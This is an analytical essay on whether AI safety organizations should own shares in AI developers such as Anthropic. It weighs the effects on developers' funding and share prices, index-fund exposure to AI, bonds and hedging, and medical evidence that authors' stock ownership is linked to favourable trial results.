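Public computing, which governments provide to researchers free or at a discount, would remove much of the cost of working on models that anyone can download. It wouldn't help with testing a closed model, which runs only where its developer allows. Organizations could also avoid paying for tests that others have already run. Hugging Face recommends publishing full test records in a shared format for this reason.

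No contract can fix researchers' pay for long, so the main alternative to holding AI shares against rising pay is a cash reserve. In the 40% example, annual costs rose by $700,000. A reserve of $2.1 million would cover that increase for three years, while covering it permanently would take $28 million of AI shares. A reserve also covers a lost grant or the sudden end of free tokens. Longterm Wiki reports that FAR AI had net assets of $22.5 million at the end of 2024 and yearly expenses of $8.6 million, enough for about two and a half years, assuming donors had not restricted the money. If the higher costs turn out to be permanent, an organization has until its reserve runs out to raise more money or decide what to stop doing.

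## Does buying or keeping the shares help the AI company?

Unlike holding cash, buying shares in Anthropic or OpenAI might help those companies. If it does, the purchase could harm a safety organization's mission even if owning the shares never affected anyone's judgement.

An investor can affect a company in four ways. Money paid for new shares in a funding round goes to the company, which can spend it on chips and staff. Money paid for existing shares goes to whoever sold them, though the purchase may raise the share price and make the company's next fundraising easier. Shares can also give the investor votes and access to management. And when a well-known investor buys shares, other people may take it as an endorsement.

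### New money in a funding round

Anthropic's first large funding round raised $124 million in 2021, and Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn had led it. The EA Forum lists Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, among the other investors. According to Anthropic, Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX, led the next round. FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares.

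Whether this money sped up AI depends on what would have happened without it. Tallinn maintains that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. He thinks that without him, Anthropic would most likely have taken venture capital from the start, as several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff did, and perhaps on better terms. He believes the founders turned to investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' profit motive to shape their early strategy. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) makes the same argument about companies in general, that refusing to fund a profitable project seldom stops it because plenty of other investors will fund it.

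Anj Midha, an early investor in Anthropic, remembers the company's first fundraising as much harder. He told the podcast The Twenty Minute VC that 21 venture capitalists said no. *The Early Days of Anthropic*, Podcast Digest's summary of the episode, reports that he had introduced the founders to 22, that most of them asked what GPT-3 was, and that the founders had hoped for $500 million but settled for $100 million. Raising money in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, seems unlikely to have been easy, though other investors might still have come forward, perhaps later or with less money.

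Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a start-up like Anthropic and estimates an 80% chance that somebody else would have supplied the same money. By that estimate, the investment leaves the company $2 million better off on average. Anthropic's first round valued it at about $1 billion, and on 23 November 2026 it was worth nearly $1.5 trillion. Even if later rounds had diluted the early investors by three quarters, $10 million invested in that first round would have become about $3.7 billion. An extra $2 million for the developer looks like a small downside compared with that much safety funding.

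However, this calculation assumes that the investment affected only the size of Anthropic's budget. If the remaining 20% is the chance that the company would never have started without the investment, then the investment made it 20 percentage points more likely that another frontier developer would exist. Whether that was good or bad depends on one's view of Anthropic, not on the return on the shares.

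Another $10 million would make almost no difference to Anthropic today. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, so the investment would add less than a hundredth of a percent to either figure. The argument about new money now applies mainly to the next start-up seeking its first funding from safety-minded donors.

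### Tallinn, Dai and the question of endorsement

Tallinn originally hoped to change the companies as well as profit from them. In a 2023 interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups. He had mixed feelings about Anthropic even when he invested, because he welcomed a company focused on safety but thought another competitor could speed up the race.

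By the time of that interview he had concluded that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute had organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and neither Anthropic nor the other AI labs he had funded would sign it. He complained that people who worried in private were avoiding public steps to address the problem. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be building such systems. He now wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

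This judgment was about his influence and did not change his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. Besides the arguments that founders can raise money elsewhere and that fast progress makes his giving more necessary, he points out that he gives more when he is richer.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about decision theory and AI risk, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round. He didn't want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that its leaders were likely to be careful enough. He had formed his impression of Dario Amodei's views on safety from a private document, *The Big Blob of Compute*. He also didn't want the investment to bias what he thought and said in Anthropic's favour.

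Dai suspected that Anthropic had invited people from the effective altruist and rationalist communities to invest in order to gain their implicit endorsement. He also considered that the company might have wanted people worried about AI to hold it to account. But as he remembers it, he would have invested through a separate vehicle whose manager held all the votes and was not known for worrying about AI risk. Dai accepted that start-ups often use this arrangement, but said there are ways to pass the votes on to the investors.

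Tallinn called Dai's refusal a fair criticism of his own policy from the standpoint of functional decision theory. He meant that people should choose as if setting a policy for everyone who reasons as they do. One investor's refusal would not have stopped Anthropic, but a refusal by every investor worried about AI might have.

Dai did not accept this support. He said he was confused about how to apply such theories in practice, and suspected that people reason too differently for one person's choice to determine anyone else's. He relied mostly on standard game theory and common-sense ethics. His case therefore rests on his arguments about endorsement and bias, and would hold even if Tallinn is right that Anthropic could have raised the money anyway.

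People disagree about how much the endorsement was worth. Another participant in the discussion argued that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because people in AI safety seemed to approve of it, which would make the approval more valuable than the cash. Tallinn thought it plausible that pointing to "aligned" investors had helped with early recruiting, but said he was unsure. He had also hesitated over signalling approval, and had discussed this at the time with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Looking back, he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

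An investor can try to avoid signaling support by saying publicly that the investment is not an endorsement. The same participant doubted that this works, because start-ups tend to shut critical investors out of later funding rounds. Tallinn criticized Anthropic publicly in a Semafor interview, but he had already bought his shares by then.

Buying listed shares mostly avoids the endorsement problem. Few people would find out that a charity had bought them, and the purchase is unlikely to influence where people choose to work. A safety organization would send a stronger signal of endorsement if it announced a large holding in one developer, particularly if it also published ratings of that developer.

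### The effect on the share price

A charity that buys shares from another investor helps the company only if the purchase raises the price. A higher price lets the company raise the same amount by issuing fewer shares, which lowers its cost of capital, the return that investors require for funding it. Finance researchers have mostly studied investors selling the shares of polluting companies, but buying should have the opposite effect.

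Berk and van Binsbergen calculate the effect of divestment using the fraction of capital that divests, the fraction of companies it avoids, and how closely the avoided companies' shares move with the rest of the market. They find that these shares move very closely with the rest, so other investors will buy them at a tiny discount.

Socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of US stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, this raises the avoided companies' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, so a company that previously needed a new project to earn 10% would now need 10.0044%. More than 80% of the market would have to divest to have a significant effect. Berk and van Binsbergen also found that companies' share prices changed little when a leading social index added or dropped them.

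Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2024), in *Sustainable Investing*, get nearly the same answer from a different model, but they show how much it depends on the number of people divesting. Their formula for the extra return that the avoided shares must offer is:

extra return = μ × λ/(1 − λ) × 1/(1 − τ) × v

- μ is the return that investors expect from the stock market above a safe investment, here 6%.
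- λ is the fraction of wealth that divests.
- τ is the fraction of the market it avoids, here 27%.
- v measures how much the avoided shares move separately from the rest, here about 0.029.

The extra return is 0.06 × 0.0204 × 1.37 × 0.029, or 0.49 basis points, when λ is 2%, and 24 basis points when λ is 50%. The paper warns against concluding that divestment never works.

*The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) argues that index funds, which hold a fixed slice of the whole market, don't buy more of a company because others are selling. That leaves fewer buyers for the unwanted shares, and those buyers want a bigger discount.

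| Model | Who divests | Rise in cost of capital, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen | 2% of wealth | 0.44 |
| Pastor and colleagues | 2% of wealth | 0.49 |
| Pastor and colleagues | 50% of wealth | 24 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 5% of investors, half of the rest passive | 1–2 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 15% of investors, 90% of the rest passive | 18–24 |

Even a noticeable rise in the cost of capital may not change what companies do. *Climate-triggered institutional price pressure* (Skiadopoulos and Xue, 2025) studied S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2021. Pressure from investors worried about climate change raised the cost of equity by up to 6% of its average, for example from 10% to 10.6%. The companies' environmental performance did not improve afterwards.

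AI safety donors are a much smaller group than climate-conscious investors. If investors with 0.1% of stock market wealth (tens of billions of dollars) refused to own AI shares, the formula gives 0.024 basis points with the other numbers unchanged. That would cost AI companies about $24,000 a year for every $10 billion they raised. AI shares probably move more independently of the market than polluters' shares do, so v should be higher. Multiplying it by ten would raise the cost to $240,000 a year, still trivial for a company raising $10 billion.

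*Analyzing divestment* (Christiano, 2019) argues that a small effect can still be worth having if it costs almost nothing. Christiano considers the first dollar of divestment extremely effective and thinks many people should own less of the companies they consider harmful. The first dollar costs little because small moves away from the best holding lose little hedging value. In the two-future example with a correlation of 0.3, the best holding for a $100 million endowment was $25 million, and selling $5 million of that costs the organization only about $46,000 in lost hedging value.

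Economists disagree about how much that sale would affect the developer. Chaudhry (2026), in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, lists studies which find that buying 1% of a company's shares raises the price by about 2%. Van Binsbergen and two other economists dispute the methods behind such estimates. If the studies are right and selling works the same way, a $5 million sale would lower Anthropic's share price by about 0.0007%. If the company then issued $50 billion of new shares before the effect faded, it would raise about $340,000 less. A safety organization might well give up $46,000 to reduce the company's funding by that much. If the effect on the price is as small as Berk and van Binsbergen's model implies, the benefit of selling would be far smaller.

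Both sums are small compared with the endowment. For a typical safety organization, the effect on the share price is a reason to own slightly fewer AI shares than hedging alone would justify, but not to avoid them entirely.

### Votes and access at Anthropic

Berk and van Binsbergen think concerned investors would do better to buy shares and vote them. Divestment usually hands the votes to people who care less. This advice works only where shareholder votes can influence the company, and they have very little influence at Anthropic.

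Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several classes of stock. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds a Class T share that lets it elect a majority of the board.

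Even a charity that owned 1% of all Class A shares would have only about 0.5% of the votes on matters that the founders can decide by themselves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. He describes an exception when most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their votes, which then follow the split among the public's Class A votes. The founders lose these votes once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days.

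Investors had more say before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that holders of voting preferred shares, the kind start-ups usually sell to investors, elected one of the seven directors. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its shareholders to approve the founders' new powers. Tallinn also had some informal influence. He did not take a board seat after leading the first round, but he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy.

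A charity with ordinary shares can still write to Anthropic's management or criticize the company publicly, but it could do both without owning any. Influence over Anthropic is therefore a weak reason to keep the shares, and selling them would give up very little influence.

### Keeping shares and accepting gifts

Anthropic keeps the money Tallinn paid in 2021 whether he keeps or sells his shares, so his choice now affects the company only through the share price, his few votes and what people infer from a sale.

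A gift of shares brings the company no new money either. Suppose an Anthropic employee offers a safety organization $10 million of shares. If the organization refuses, the employee keeps the shares or gives them to another charity, and Anthropic is no poorer. If it accepts and sells, it has $10 million for safety work, and the sale lowers the share price very slightly. An organization that worries about helping Anthropic should therefore accept and sell the shares rather than refuse them, unless accepting would look like an endorsement or make the organization reluctant to criticize Anthropic.

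The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds Class N shares, which have no votes but generally turn into Class A when they pass to an unaffiliated owner. A charity that accepted some as a gift would probably gain votes, though too few to outvote the founders. If it refused, the shares would stay with the fund, which Anthropic owns.

Once the lockup ends and a charity can sell its donated shares, keeping them supports the price about as much as buying the same number would. The charity had good reason to accept the shares as a gift, but it needs a separate reason, such as hedging, to keep them.

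## Does a broad index fund avoid the conflict that a stake in one developer creates?

A charity that sells donated AI shares usually puts the money in an index fund. Such a fund buys shares in every company on a published list, generally in proportion to the value of each company's publicly tradable shares, so nobody at the charity picks the companies. Switching to the fund removes most of the charity's financial interest in any one developer, but leaves it with a large interest in the AI industry, because AI companies now make up so much of the stock market.

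### How much AI does an index fund own?

Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, found that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the S&P 500 in October. The list uses a classification by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan and includes 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. A narrower definition would give a lower figure, but a few very large companies would still account for much of it. 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026) ("Behind $32 trillion of market value"), which retells a Bloomberg analysis, puts Nvidia at about 8% of the index and Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together at about 15%.

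A $200 million endowment invested in an S&P 500 fund has about $97 million in AI-linked companies, including $16 million in Nvidia. In Bianco's comparison with earlier booms, only nineteenth-century railroads had a higher peak concentration.

The Nasdaq-100 tracks 100 of the largest companies on the Nasdaq exchange and leaves out banks and insurers. It includes all five of the large companies above, so its AI weight is almost certainly higher than the S&P 500's.

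A world index is less concentrated. American companies make up roughly three fifths of a typical one, so if 49% of that share is AI-linked, American AI-linked companies are about 29% of the index. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea add several percentage points. A reasonable estimate for a world fund is about 35%, using the same broad definition of AI-linked companies, which includes utilities.

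Staff are likely to have similar exposure through their pensions. Bloomberg reviewed more than 70 pension funds and found that about 44% of their stock investments were in technology companies. A safety organization that removed every AI company from its endowment would probably still employ people whose retirement savings depend on those companies.

### When do the developers join the indexes?

Index funds have held a stake in a frontier developer for years through Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. They also have indirect stakes in Anthropic, through Amazon and Alphabet, and in OpenAI, through Microsoft. SpaceX, which has its own AI business, listed in June 2026. It joined the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, about a week later and the Nasdaq-100 within a month, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026).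 OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing that could come in 2027.

Anthropic's shares are now entering most of the large indexes, with one important exception.

| Index | What it covers | Anthropic's entry |
|---|---|---|
| MSCI global standard indexes | Large companies worldwide | Close of trading on 30 November 2026 |
| Russell 1000 | Large US companies | Expected after trading on 11 December 2026 |
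| Nasdaq-100 | Large nonfinancial companies on Nasdaq | 21 December 2026 |
| FTSE All-World | Large and mid-sized companies worldwide | 21 December 2026 |
| S&P 500 | Large US companies that meet extra tests | November 2027 at the earliest |

The MSCI and FTSE dates come from 中财网's *Anthropic指数纳入即将生效 机构资金或驱动反弹* ("Anthropic's index inclusion about to take effect", 2026). Nasdaq's fast track requires only 15 days of trading, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

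The S&P 500 is slower to add giant new companies because S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) decided, after a consultation, not to relax its rules for them. A company must still have traded for 12 months, have at least 10% of its shares available to the public, and have made a profit both in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined. The same decision made it easier for giant new companies to enter S&P's total-market indexes, which now admit some of them with less than 10% of their shares available. An organization could therefore own Anthropic through a total-market fund but not through an S&P 500 fund.

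Anthropic's initial index weights are small. Indexes count only the shares available to the public, which Vanguard expected to be 5% to 7% of the company in *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports that funds tracking the Nasdaq-100 hold more than $800 billion, so buying $6 billion of Anthropic would give it a weight of about 0.75%. JPMorgan expects them to buy more than $12 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which would raise the weight to about 1.5%.

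In a fund covering the whole American market, Anthropic's weight is closer to 0.15%. If Nvidia's $5 trillion is 8% of the S&P 500, the index is worth about $63 trillion. MarketWatch put Anthropic's market value at $1.58 trillion on 3 December, and 6% of that is about $95 billion, or 0.15% of the index. A $200 million endowment in such a fund would own about $300,000 of Anthropic.

Anthropic's weight in a broad index fund will grow as insiders become free to sell. McCann (2026), in *What Anthropic's IPO Means for Your Index Fund*, expects little effect on most funds at first and says that lockups will determine the long-term impact. If 60% of Anthropic's shares eventually count as public and prices stay the same, its weight in the American market would be about 1.5%, ten times what it is now. A board that approved an index fund in December 2026 because the fund held almost no Anthropic stock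 would need to check again after the lockups end.

### What would it cost to leave AI out?

Excluding a single developer costs very little. If Anthropic is 0.15% of a fund and doubles in price, an organization that excluded it misses a gain of 0.15%, or $300,000 on a $200 million endowment. Excluding Alphabet would cost more because it is a much larger part of the index.

Excluding the whole AI industry is a bigger step, but it loses less diversification than one might expect. Suppose the AI half of the S&P 500 has a volatility of 28% a year, the other half 14%, and the two move independently. The whole index then has a volatility of about 15.7%, which is higher than that of the half without AI. A fund with 35% in AI would be slightly less volatile than the half without AI, at 13.4%, and volatility is lowest with 20% in AI, at 12.5%.

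These volatilities are invented, but the assumption of independence has some support. Bianco found that the correlation between the AI companies and the rest of the index, measured over the previous six months, had turned slightly negative. The correlation probably won't stay that low in a general recession, when most shares fall together. But a higher correlation would strengthen the risk case for excluding AI companies. At 0.5, the whole index would have a volatility of 18.3%, while the half without AI would remain at 14%.

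The larger cost is the return an organization gives up by excluding AI companies if they keep outperforming the market. Between ChatGPT's release and early November 2026, the S&P 500 gained nearly $32 trillion in value, roughly doubling to about $63 trillion. Ten AI-related companies provided more than half of that gain. If they made up a quarter of the index at the start, the rest rose by at most 70%. Ignoring dividends, $200 million would have grown to about $410 million in the full index and to no more than $340 million without the ten.

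AI shares may not repeat their past gains. Suppose everything else stays flat. If AI shares triple, a world fund with 35% in AI gains 70%, while a fund with none gains nothing. If AI shares fall by 60%, the world fund loses 21%. An organization that excludes AI is therefore also making a large bet, though it may not see it that way.

An organization may also find AI harder to remove from an index fund than it expected. Funds that exclude technology companies usually follow the standard industry classification, which puts Amazon and Tesla among consumer companies and Alphabet and Meta among communication companies. Such a fund drops Nvidia but keeps Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. If technology is two fifths of the index, excluding it raises the combined weight of Amazon, Tesla, Alphabet and Meta from 15% to 25%. An organization that wants to avoid AI developers therefore needs its own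 exclusion list, which an investment manager can apply to an account that otherwise follows the index.

Investing abroad helps less than it used to. After the American midterm elections in November, investors feared that newly elected Democrats would slow the building of data centres. US shares fell, a sharp drop in Seoul triggered an automatic halt in trading, and the Tokyo and Taipei markets entered bear markets (falls of 20% or more).

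Excluding particular investments can be expensive for an endowment that uses many outside managers, an argument Schanzenbach and Sitkoff make about universities. They also say that American law allows a charity to divest for nonfinancial reasons only if divesting fits its purpose and the effect on the portfolio is reasonable in light of that purpose. Their rough test is whether the charity could have spent money directly on the same goal. A safety organization should pass more easily than a university, because it could clearly spend money to keep its evaluations independent.

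### Are bonds a workable alternative?

Government bonds remove nearly all the conflict, because their value depends mainly on interest rates and inflation, which no plausible finding about an AI model would affect much.

A broad corporate bond fund does not fully avoid the conflict, because it now lends partly to the AI industry. Technology companies had issued $296 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026 by 12 October, more than any other industry outside finance. Data centres drove technology companies' share of new high-yield bonds, which come from riskier borrowers, to a record 19.7%.

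A lender still has much less at stake than a shareholder. A bond that pays $5 a year pays $5 whether the company's shares double or halve, as long as the company can meet its debts. A bad evaluation that took 5% off Alphabet's share price would hardly change the value of Alphabet's bonds. But a halt to AI training could ruin a company that borrowed heavily to build data centres, so high-yield bond funds retain some of the conflict.

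The drawback of government bonds is their low return. If they earn 2% a year after inflation, a $200 million endowment can spend only $4 million a year without shrinking, compared with $10 million at a return of 5%.

But a safety organization may not need its endowment to last forever. At a 2% return, $200 million can support spending of $10 million a year for about 26 years. That should be enough for someone who expects the most important decisions about advanced AI within the next ten or fifteen years. Bonds are a reasonable choice for an organization that expects to spend its money while the problem is still open, though a poor one if it wants to exist in a century.

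### Which findings would cost the holder money?

Two hypothetical organizations each have a $200 million endowment. One has $80 million (40%) in a single AI developer and the rest in assets unrelated to AI. The other has everything in a world index fund, with 35% in AI-linked companies, including 2% in the same developer. The table uses invented price changes to show how different events would affect each endowment.

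| Event | Price change | 40% in one developer | World index fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging evaluation of the developer | Developer −5% | −$4 million | −$0.2 million |
| Favourable evaluation of a rival | Developer −2%, rival +2% | −$1.6 million | +$0.12 million |
| Rule that binds every developer | All AI shares −10% | −$8 million | −$7 million |
| Moratorium on training | All AI shares −40% | −$32 million | −$28 million |

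Diversification cuts an endowment's loss from a damaging evaluation by 95%. At a 5% payout, the developer's shareholder has $200,000 less to spend each year, about one researcher's salary, while the index holder has $10,000 less. The index holder may lose even less if customers leave the criticized developer for its competitors. A 0.3% rise in the index's other AI shares would offset the entire $200,000 fall in the value of its holding.

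The conflict is easier to overlook when an evaluator praises a rival of the company it has a stake in. An evaluator that owned part of Anthropic would lose money by finding that OpenAI's newest model was safer, even if its report never mentioned Anthropic. An index fund holder would gain slightly from the same finding if the rival made up 5% of the index, as assumed in the table. Its gains and losses from ranking one developer above another nearly cancel out. This is a strong reason for organizations that publish comparisons to avoid single-developer stakes, and it helps explain why many conflict-of-interest policies exempt diversified funds.

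An index fund does little to reduce exposure to rules that apply to the whole industry. The index holder loses $28 million in the moratorium, only an eighth less than the organization with $80 million in one company. If it held a fund that tracks the S&P 500, the most popular index in America, it would lose about $39 million, because 49% of that fund is in AI-linked companies. An organization that sold all its Anthropic shares to become more independent and bought an S&P 500 fund could therefore have more to lose from a moratorium than before.

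The comparison favours the single-developer holder by assuming that its other $120 million is unrelated to AI. If that money were in the same world fund, a 40% fall would cost the holder another $16.8 million, bringing its loss to about $49 million.

A moratorium wouldn't affect all AI shares equally either. Alphabet and Amazon have large businesses that would continue, while a company that only develops AI might lose most of its value. But Dina reports that Jaan Tallinn has said current models could remain in use during the halt he wants. Developers could then keep charging for their existing models, and companies that sell chips for training new ones might lose more. The index fund holds far more Nvidia than Anthropic, so it is hard to say which of the two organizations would lose more.

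Gains in other shares may offset part of the index holder's loss. In the October sell-off, gains by other large American companies offset about 26% of the losses in AI shares. The same pattern would reduce the $28 million loss to about $21 million. The organization with the single-developer stake would get a similar offset if it kept its other $120 million in shares of non-AI companies.

Industry-wide rules can also affect developers differently, so a stake in one developer can still create a conflict. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied that limiting this kind of prediction alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that might be riskier. A safety organization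 asked to judge this dispute should not own a large stake in either company. An index fund would be acceptable, because the organization would gain little from favouring either side.

### How much can one organization move the market?

The losses in the table are based on the assumption that each event is certain to happen if the organization speaks up. That is roughly right for a damaging evaluation, which one team can publish on its own, but badly wrong for a moratorium, which needs government action and would have many other causes.

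If a report has a 50% chance of lowering the developer's share price by 5%, publishing it would cost the single-developer holder $2 million on average and the index holder $100,000. If a campaign by the same organization makes a moratorium 0.1 percentage points more likely, the expected cost is $32,000 with the single-developer stake and $28,000 with the index fund. At a 5% payout, that $28,000 would reduce the index holder's yearly budget by $1,400 on average.

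For a small organization, the sector-wide conflict is large in total but gives it very little financial stake in any single decision. The firm-specific conflict can give it a significant financial stake in what a particular report says, and diversification nearly eliminates that conflict. An index fund therefore looks like a good solution for an evaluator that mostly tests individual models.

A broad index fund does less to avoid the conflict for influential campaigners. If a coalition could make a moratorium 5 percentage points more likely, each member with $200 million in the fund would lose an expected $1.4 million. A major funder has the same problem on a larger scale, because its choices affect what dozens of organizations campaign for. People also do not necessarily weigh their interests by calculating marginal probabilities. A director who knows that a moratorium would cut the endowment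 by a seventh may find the idea less attractive.

Index funds also give their owners a reason to want AI to be safe. Of the $200 million, $130 million is in companies without links to AI, such as banks, hospitals and food producers, and an AI-assisted cyberattack could damage all of them. A safety rule that lowers the value of AI shares by 1% costs the index holder $700,000, but the holder recovers that loss if the rule raises the value of the other companies by 0.54%. An organization that holds only cash and a developer's shares gets none of that benefit.

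This argument covers only harms that investors can foresee and that fall on listed companies. A catastrophe that ended stock markets would barely affect share prices beforehand, because nobody could profit from predicting it.

An endowment in a broad index fund still loses money on its AI holdings if regulation shrinks the industry. Defenders of index funds also call them neutral, because they own whatever the market owns and would shift away from AI in that case, but the shift happens through the same fall in share prices that causes the loss. The fund also shifts towards AI when AI shares outperform the rest of the market. If AI shares triple while everything else stays flat, a fund with 35% in AI ends up with 62%, so the organization's financial stake in the industry would be greatest when the industry was most powerful.

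### Is one developer's share a good hedge?

Shares in a single AI developer are probably a worse hedge against fast AI progress than a basket of AI companies, because much of what moves one company's share price is unrelated to how fast AI is improving. Hedging is therefore probably not a good reason for a board to accept the conflict that comes with a single-developer stake.

Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market are an extreme example. Its shares closed below the $83 offer price on 25 November, and MarketWatch reports that they had risen nearly 50% from their lowest close by 3 December. An $80 million holding would have gained almost $40 million in six trading days. The need for safety work can hardly have grown by half in that time. Some of the rise may have come from expectations that index funds would buy the shares, which has nothing to do with progress in AI. Before the listing,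 the bank Berenberg estimated that these funds could buy more than $19 billion of the shares in the first month.

Extra volatility of this kind weakens the hedge in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose a basket of AI companies has a volatility of 30% and a correlation of 0.3 with AI progress, the figure used earlier for a simple hedge. A single developer's share moves with the basket but also reacts to its own news, such as lawsuits, departures and lost customers, which brings its volatility to 60%. If that news is unrelated to AI progress, the share's correlation with progress is:

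0.3 × 30% / 60% = 0.15

In the earlier two-future example, where a dollar is worth three times as much if progress is fast, halving the correlation from 0.3 to 0.15 cuts the best holding from 25% of the endowment to 12.5% and reduces the benefit by about three quarters. The calculation assumes that both investments rise or fall by 60%, which makes the single share look better than it should because its swings would be larger.

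| Holding | Correlation with AI progress | Value to a $200 million endowment |
|---|---|---|
| 25% in an AI basket | 0.3 | +$2.3 million |
| 35% in AI, as in a world fund | 0.3 | +$1.9 million |
| 49% in AI, as in an S&P 500 fund | 0.3 | about zero |
| 12.5% in one developer | 0.15 | +$0.6 million |
| 40% in one developer | 0.15 | −$2.2 million |

The 40% holding is too large even for an organization that cares only about hedging. The harm from its swings in value outweighs the benefit of its link with AI progress, leaving the organization as badly off as if it had lost $2.2 million. A damaging report about the developer could cost it another $4 million.

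An ordinary world fund already holds a larger share of AI stocks than the best hedge in this example, and an S&P 500 fund holds so much that the hedging benefit disappears. The table's exact figures mean little because they are based on the assumptions that the rest of each fund stays steady and that AI shares return no more on average than other investments. However, an organization with most of its endowment in index funds probably doesn't need to buy more AI shares to hedge against fast progress. It may have reason to own fewer than those funds hold, especially if its donors' wealth also depends on AI.

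A developer can even lose value because its models have become more powerful. The Trump administration, for example, decided to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, and Tallinn welcomed this. Blocking a release reduces the company's revenue just when its technology has become dangerous, which is when a safety organization would want its hedge to pay out. Competitors that can still sell their models might gain, and a basket that includes them would capture some of that gain.

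While testing an unreleased model in confidence, an evaluator that owns shares in the developer may learn something that would move the share price. Selling the shares before the news is public could be illegal insider trading, so the organization might have to keep an investment that it has good reason to think will fall. It could still sell a broad index fund without much difficulty, because information about one model is little help in predicting the price of a fund that holds thousands of companies.

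An organization that wants more AI exposure than an index fund provides could buy shares in the industry's suppliers instead of a developer. An unfavorable report on one developer would then have little effect on the organization's endowment. A moratorium would still be expensive. If the endowment held $80 million in suppliers' shares, a 40% fall would cost it $32 million, the same loss as in the earlier example with one developer's shares.

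## Does owning shares bias what researchers and institutions conclude?

A safety organization that owns shares in an AI developer can lose money by publishing bad news about it, but that doesn't prove the loss would change what the organization publishes. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers often own shares in the companies whose drugs they test, and from the credit rating agency Moody's, which rated companies that its largest shareholders had invested in. In both fields, judgements tend to be more favourable where there is a financial tie. It is much harder to tell how much of the difference is bias, and few studies look at shares separately from other financial ties.

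### Researchers who own shares in the sponsor

*Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) comes closest to isolating the effect of shares. It covers 509 randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, from three leading medical journals between 2013 and 2015. A trial counted as positive if the treatment did significantly better than the alternative on the trial's main measure.

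In 81 of the trials, at least one author owned stock in the company that paid for the work. Of these, 61 (75%) had positive results, compared with 172 (40%) of the other 428. After adjustment for funding and the authors' other ties, the odds of a positive result (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) were 3.53 times as high when an author owned stock. That would raise a 40% chance of a positive result to about 70%, though the data are consistent with anything from 51% to 84%. Grants, personal fees, patents and employment had no significant link to the result after the same adjustment.

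Company funding alone can't explain the gap. Companies were the only funders of 148 trials, and exactly half of these had an author with stock. The published totals imply that at least 73% of the trials in that half were positive, compared with at most 53% in the other half.

But stock may be a proxy for other ties to the company, such as employment. Companies often pay their staff partly in shares, so many of the shareholders were probably employees, and it can be hard to separate the effects of ties that usually occur together. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado advise caution for this reason. They also note that an earlier study of major heart trials found no link between authors' stock and results, though they suspect that authors under-reported their holdings at the time.

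### Most studies mix shares with other money

Medical guidelines usually treat shares as one of many financial ties. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a guideline for trial protocols, lists stock alongside grants, consulting fees, speaking fees and patents. Researchers have mostly measured such ties together, so their results provide little evidence about shares alone.

*Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) searched a random sample of 195 drug trials for payments from the drug's manufacturer to the first and last authors. The result was positive in 103 of the 132 trials (78%) where at least one of them had a tie, and in 33 of the 63 (52%) where neither did. Adjusted for funding, the odds of a positive result were 3.57 times as high with a tie. But only 10% of these investigators owned stock,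 while 39% received advisory or consulting payments, so the finding is better evidence about fees than about shares. Among treatment studies published in two leading journals in 2001, the odds of a positive result were 2.35 times as high when an author had a conflict of interest, but that figure also combines different kinds of tie.

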